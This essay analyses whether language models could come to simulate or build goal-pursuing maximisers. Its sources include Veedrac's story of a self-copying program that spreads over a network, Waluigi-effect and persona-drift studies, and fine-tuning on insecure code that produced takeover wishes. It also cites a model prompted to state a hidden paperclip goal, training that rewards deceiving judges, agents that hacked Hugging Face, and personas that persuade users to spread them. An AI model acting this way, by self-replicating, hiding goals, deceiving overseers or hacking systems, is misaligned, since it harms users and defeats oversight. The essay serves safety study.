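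In the worst case, one of the model's answers proposes keeping track of the remaining time, and another rebuilds the original program so that it can be improved. Copies spread to other machines on the local network. Many duplicate one another's work until one branch starts recording its results in a database. This branch becomes better coordinated than the rest and shuts them down. Veedrac describes the system as evolving "around the model", which is itself no cleverer than before.

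The original program has a stated goal, but it isn't a maximiser in the strict sense because it tries every idea on the list without comparing anything. It also wouldn't steer well, because it stops at the end of the list even if nothing has worked. But if the branch with the database evaluates its results and keeps whatever brings in more paperclips, it is a maximiser spread over many small programs. Veedrac accepts that one could call the whole structure an agent, and thinks it would probably have to become one before it could threaten humanity.

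The story is therefore mainly about a model that builds a maximiser without being one or aiming to build one. It does little to weaken premise 1. Veedrac even claims that very few things other than agents could destroy humanity so reliably, which is close to the defender's view that only a maximiser can narrow a whole planet. The essay gives no argument for this claim, and the production web and the grey goo are possible exceptions.

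The new maximiser formed outside the model and uses it as a component. It was never a character inside the model, so it had nothing to escape from, and somebody guarding against escape would have seen the model only answer a question about paperclips. The two-premise argument applies only if every maximiser is simulated, so it no longer applies once this one exists.

Banning this answer wouldn't help much. When the user forbids the model to call itself, its answer is to call another model instead. When the user asks only for advice about running a paperclip factory, the advice leads to self-copying machines. Veedrac argues that a system very good at finding effective answers will find dangerous ones, because some dangerous answers are effective.

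The user's refusal to run the program is still a safeguard, though Veedrac concedes that refusing would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the program run. The worst case also assumes that a model could build a large and robust system out of ten-second pieces of thought. The essay describes this vividly but gives no evidence for it.

### Models that use tools

These arguments assume that the host only predicts. Developers now also train language models by *reinforcement*, in which the model attempts a task, often by running commands or using other programs, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result.

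This removes janus's reason for thinking that the simulator has no goals of its own, because training now does depend on the consequences of the model's output. The trained model still needn't be a maximiser, since natural selection also depends on consequences and didn't make taste buds into maximisers. Bereska and Gavves say that reinforcement creates an agent on top of the predictor, and that training on human approval directly optimises a model to deceive the people who judge it. The second claim is too strong, since such training favours deception only where a deceptive answer wins more approval than an honest one, but this will sometimes happen when the judges can't check the answer.

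If a model trained in this way does pursue a goal, the host itself may be the maximiser, and whether a simulated character could escape it is then irrelevant.

Tools also change what reaches the outside. A tool-using model usually runs inside a loop much like the one in Veedrac's story, in which software carries out the model's commands and shows it the results. Like the officials' weekly reports, these results let the model correct its mistakes and try again. Hosts can now act on live systems, as METR, a group that evaluates AI models, documented in its August 2026 report on OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face (reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Veedrac's user could read the program and choose not to run it, but somebody who lets a model run its own commands may see them only after they have taken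 effect.

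## Selection among the characters a language model simulates

Even a language model that only predicts text contains something like a population of characters, because a half-finished text could continue in the voice of any of many characters. Each new word fits some of them better than others. If this selection favoured maximisers, the language model might end up simulating one that nobody had asked for. In the simplest model of this selection, the text settles on a single character, but maximisers have no advantage.

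### A weighted mixture

Suppose a language model is a mixture of characters. Each character has a *weight*, p, which is the probability that this character is producing the text, and the weights add up to 1. Each character also gives every possible next word x a probability, q(x). The model's own probability for x is the weighted average of the characters' probabilities:

P(x) = Σ p · q(x)

Once x has appeared, Bayes' rule gives each character a new weight:

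p′ = p · q(x) / P(x)

This is the replicator equation, with the probability a character gave to the word replacing that character's fitness, and P(x) replacing mean fitness. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) compares such updating to natural selection without variation in a changing environment. Chance affects the mixture through the choice of words, rather than through accidental deaths as in a biological population.

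Cleo Nardo describes language models in roughly this way in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), with training setting the starting weights. There is more than one way to divide a model into characters, as noted in the discussion under the post. We could even count every complete text as a separate character who says exactly that text. The equations would then hold for any model, so we would learn nothing from them about a particular one. The useful claim is that a model divides into recognisable characters who would each carry on much as they began, and real models may fit this only loosely.

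### Why no character can expect to gain

For example, a text might contain only the words "yes" and "no". Character A says "yes" 90% of the time and character B says it 60% of the time. A starts with a weight of 1% and B with 99%, so the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6, or 60.3%.

| Next word | Probability | A's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 60.3% | 1.49% |
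| "no" | 39.7% | 0.25% |

If the program picks the word at these probabilities, A's expected weight is 0.603 × 1.49% + 0.397 × 0.25%, which is 1%, exactly where it started. The same happens with any characters and any number of words. To find a character's expected weight, we multiply each possible new weight by the probability of the word that leads to it and add up the results:

Σ P(x) · p · q(x) / P(x) = p · Σ q(x) = p

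P(x) cancels out, and the character's probabilities for all the words add up to 1. A quantity like this, whose expected future value always equals its present value, is a *martingale*.

One character still ends up with nearly all the weight, because A and B keep speaking differently and a long text will contain either about 90% "yes" or about 60%. Since A's expected weight is still 1%, that character must be A in 1% of texts. We would get the same distribution of texts if we drew one character at random at the start, with chances equal to the initial weights, and let that character write everything.

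Even if character A is a maximiser trying to control the text, it wins only one time in a hundred. A can choose which words to favour, but it can make one word more likely only by making others less likely. The text settles on one character without being steered there, as in neutral drift, where a type's chance of taking over equals its share of the population.

Bayesian updating usually favours whoever predicts best. Mira took Tom's money because it rained on 60% of days. If somebody had instead drawn each day's weather at random, using the market's price as the chance of rain, Mira's expected share of the money would never have changed. A model that continues its own text is in the same position, because it tests the characters against words drawn from their own combined predictions.

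The result is therefore less reassuring when other people supply some of the words. A user can raise A's weight as far as she likes by typing lines that only A would be likely to say. Even 1% can be a lot, because a host that ran a million separate texts would get about 10,000 from A.

### Always taking the likeliest word

A program can pick the most likely word every time instead of sampling from the model's probabilities. Both A and B prefer "yes", so the text then repeats "yes" forever. Each "yes" multiplies A's odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. A starts at odds of 1 to 99 and has 57% of the weight after 12 words and more than 99% after 23.

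This is steering, because if somebody inserts a "no", A's odds fall to a quarter of what they were but recover within four words. Under a milder rule, the program squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. This makes likely words likelier still, but it raises A's expected weight only from 1% to about 1.12% after a single word.

A gains because it is more predictable than B, whether or not it is a maximiser. A maximiser whose next word depends on a complicated plan may well be harder to predict than an ordinary speaker. Suppose such a maximiser takes A's place, with a starting weight of 30%, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, half of what B gives it. "Yes" is still the most likely word, at 51%, so the program picks it every time. The maximiser's odds against B halve with each word, and after ten words its weight is about 0.04%.

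However, a patient maximiser could exploit the rule by saying "yes" every time, which is the word the program would pick anyway. Each "yes" multiplies its odds against B by 1 ÷ 0.6, so its weight grows from 1% to about 63% in ten words. If it then switches to a different word, that word becomes the likeliest, and the program has to pick it.

The same patience does not raise the maximiser's average weight if the program samples words at the model's probabilities. B would say "yes" ten times in a row about 0.6% of the time, so only about 1.6% of texts begin with ten yeses. The maximiser has 63% of the weight in those texts and none in the rest, so its average weight across all texts is still 1%.

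### The Waluigi effect

Nardo argues that a hidden bad character has a different kind of advantage. He calls such a character a Waluigi, after Luigi's mischievous rival in Nintendo's games. Suppose somebody prompts a model with a dialogue in which Bob agrees that croissants are terrible and says he would never eat one. A reader who saw this on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants, because rules stated in a story are often broken later. The model has learned from such stories, so its mixture of characters contains both a sincere Bob and a Bob who is pretending. Nardo adds that once a prompt has specified a character in detail, specifying the opposite character takes very little extra information, because only the direction of the traits changes.

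The pretender mostly talks like the sincere Bob, so nothing Bob says can rule the pretender out. But if Bob says even once that he loves croissants, the sincere Bob's weight drops to almost nothing and stays there. Nardo concludes that a long enough conversation will end with the pretender. As evidence, Nardo cites a collection of examples in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, turned rude and never became polite again.

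A reader found the flaw in this argument with a small example. In a version of it, the sincere Bob never praises croissants, the pretender does so in half of his replies, and the pretender starts with a weight of 10%. The chance that the first reply exposes him is 5%. Each innocent reply makes the pretender less likely, so the chance that he is first exposed in the second reply is 2.5%, and it keeps halving with each later reply. Every reply carries some risk, but these chances add up to only 10%, so the pretender never appears in nine conversations out of ten. Although he can't go back into hiding once exposed, his total chance of exposure is no higher than his starting weight.

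Other readers partly restored the argument by pointing out that a model can take account of only a limited stretch of text, its *context window*. If the window holds ten replies, ten innocent ones cut the pretender's odds by a factor of 1,024, but further innocent replies can't cut them any more. Suppose also that once he has revealed himself, he praises croissants in every reply, so that the evidence always stays in the window. He is then certain to reveal himself eventually. In half of the conversations that are still innocent after ten replies, he will do so within about 13,000 more.

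With a window of 100 replies, the same calculation gives more than 10³¹ replies, far longer than any real conversation. But forgetting helps pretenders most when they rarely slip. If a pretender slips only once in a thousand replies, 100 innocent replies are hardly any evidence against him, and half of the innocent conversations would turn within about 7,600 replies.

A forgetful model can generate text that leads to a state it can't leave, even if that state doesn't involve a rebel. Nardo accepted in the discussion that the collapse isn't inevitable, and that endlessly repeating one word is another such state. This repetition has the same advantage as the pretender, in that the model can't leave it, but it involves no aims.

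### Characters that exploit the model's mistakes

In *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it*, Mikhail Samin grants that no character can expect to gain in the ideal case, but his argument is about models that fall short of it. He asks the reader to imagine being a character in a room with a microphone that will pick one of the words spoken nearby. Louder words are more likely to be picked, and the chosen word determines which worlds the model simulates next. A clever character with a goal would move closer to the microphone or shout. It might also announce that the next two thousand pages will be its inner monologue, so that the story doesn't move on to somebody else.

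Samin's microphone is a metaphor. In an exact mixture, no character can shout, because each character's probabilities add up to 1. He claims that real models have weaknesses that let some characters do something similar. A model has limited processing power, so it learns shortcuts that work well on human text. Training on that text doesn't correct the errors these shortcuts cause when the model continues its own writing, because the model doesn't generate text during that training. When it later generates text, each error becomes part of the text it has to continue.

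In the discussion, he gives the example of a model that mentions green things slightly too often. As they accumulate, the model may respond by mentioning fewer, or it may infer that the author loves green and mention even more, until it writes about nothing else. This is a good account of how a small bias could steer a text, and it is a case of narrowing without a maximiser, since green objects have no goals.

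The process can produce a maximiser only if the errors favour characters who pursue goals, and the direction of this bias matters more than its size. Suppose the errors multiply the odds of such characters by 1.001 with every word. A character that starts at one in a million would have half the weight after about 14,000 words. If the errors instead divided the odds by 1.001 with every word, a character with half the weight would fall to one in a million over the same number of words.

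Samin expects the dangerous direction because agents take deliberate steps to survive and can learn how the text selects among them. A character might also stumble on a trick that works, and the model might then simulate successors who use it on purpose. These successors would be new variants, so the process would do more than change the weights of characters already in the mixture. But Samin also suggests that the process could stall, either because the model can't simulate anyone cleverer than people or because the text becomes too clever for the model to rate it as plausible human writing. He says he isn't confident in his intuitions.

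The rule about expected weights still holds for an imperfect model, at least if the program samples at the model's own probabilities. If a model tends to drift towards schemers, then texts that end with a schemer had a high probability under that model from the start. But an imperfect model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in human writing. Schemers might take over one human story in a hundred but most of the very long texts that the model would produce. Anyone who wants to rely on a starting weight of 1% therefore has to measure it in the model's own long texts rather than in the training data.

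Samin notes that even with an exact mixture, there is still a danger that a maximiser will arise inside a simulated world. A story about kindly scientists, for example, may be one in which they build a maximiser. The cap applies to the combined weight of all the stories in which a maximiser eventually appears, which may be much greater than the weight of the characters who are maximisers at the start.

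### Whether real models keep their averages steady

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a related rule in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using models that included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under this rule, a consistent Bayesian's average prediction shouldn't change merely because it has made up extra data. The researchers gave the models simple artificial data whose order didn't matter and let them generate more. The average predictions stayed steady over short runs but drifted over longer ones.

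In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while it could see its earlier answers. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Showing the model five answers it had given separately beforehand removed most of the shift. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary for the rule to hold but doesn't prove that it does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in strategy games, by contrast, models' updating starts out roughly Bayesian and gets worse over long interactions.

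These results support Samin's premise that real models depart from the ideal. They don't test his conclusion, because the experimenters didn't check whether the departures favoured characters with goals.

### Drift in long conversations

Studies of *persona drift* come closer, since they follow the character that a model presents. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. They found the direction in that activity that separates the models' usual helpful assistant from the average of the other roles. They used it to track the models through 100 conversations on each kind of topic, each up to 15 turns long, with another model playing the user.

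The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. Models that were further from the assistant character after one turn were more likely to give a harmful answer on the next. Limiting how far the models' internal activity could move cut harmful answers to one set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60%, without making the models less capable on the tests used.

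Models that drift away from the assistant character don't seem to become maximisers. When Lu and colleagues pushed three models far from the assistant, two became mystical and theatrical. In Llama 3.3 70B, "procrastinator" was among the five roles least like the default assistant, while "strategic" was among the five traits most like it.

The drift also doesn't look permanent. A reply's position depended much more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position, although the messages depended on the conversation so far. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tests 23 models in long coding sessions, also found that a single intervention, which it calls an anchor, largely restored the assistant's manner, while condensing the earlier part of the session didn't reliably restore it. These findings count against the strong form of Nardo's conjecture, in which the first character can't return.

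*ContextEcho* found substantial drift in some models during coding, where Lu and colleagues had found little. Session length may explain the difference, since some of *ContextEcho*'s measurements covered up to 1,500 steps. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

Neither study tests Samin's claim. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, half of the text came from a simulated user, and 15 turns is short for a process that might need many thousands of words. A proper test would, over many runs, let a model continue its own text for a very long time and check whether characters who pursue goals and understand their situation become more common. It would also compare different ways of picking words, because always taking the most likely word can produce drift by itself.

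### How fine-tuning changes the starting weights

Developers can change which character appears by *fine-tuning* a model, which means training it further on chosen examples. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats each example as evidence about who the assistant is. It uses this idea to explain a result by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code for simple tasks. The model's output then included wishes to harm people or take over the world, though the examples had mentioned neither.

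The mixture shows how this could happen. Suppose a malicious programmer would put a security flaw into half of such answers and an honest programmer into 1 in 100. Each flawed answer multiplies the malicious character's odds by 50, so two would raise its probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 71%. Real training adjusts a model much more gradually, but in the same direction.

The calculation also explains why, as Marks and colleagues report, models don't become broadly harmful when the training prompts ask for insecure code. An honest programmer would supply such code on request almost as readily as a malicious one, so the answers are hardly any evidence of malice.

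In fine-tuning, the words come from outside the model, so the weights can move steadily in one direction, as Mira's wealth did. The trainers who caused the harmful behaviour did not have to want it to select for it, much as a farmer can select for plants that hold on to their grain without meaning to. Fine-tuning is not evidence for or against Samin's claim, because the process he describes is supposed to happen after training has stopped.

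Marks and colleagues also show that a few words can bring out a maximiser. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. They think it very unlikely that training had given Claude this goal, and suggest that it came from familiar stories about AI. The paperclip maximiser therefore had some weight in the mixture of characters, but bringing it out took a prompt that would fit hardly any other character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether the underlying model has aims of its own that no character expresses.

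### Personas that spread between users

A persona could also spread by getting people to carry it from one conversation to another. Suppose it persuades users to post a text online, and other users paste that text into their own chats, which brings the persona back. If each conversation leads to 1.1 others on average, the number of new conversations per round grows a thousandfold in 73 rounds, but at an average of 0.9 the persona dies out.

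The cap on expected weight doesn't apply here, because the pasted text comes from outside the model. The persona is now a replicator in the ordinary sense, with copies that can vary and compete. Selection would favour traits that make people pass the persona on, and flattery or an air of mystery might work as well as a plan. A maximiser that understood people could do better than a persona with only those traits, but a persona could spread without comparing options.

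Later models might also be trained on the posted texts. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many descriptions of Pangolin, an assistant that answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. A model can therefore learn a persona from written descriptions alone.

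That is evidence for one step in the process, but not for the spread itself. Lu and colleagues ran each conversation separately, so we can't tell from their results whether a persona would pass from one user to the next. Even clear evidence of such spread wouldn't confirm Samin's argument, in which the characters gain influence inside a single text without anyone's help.
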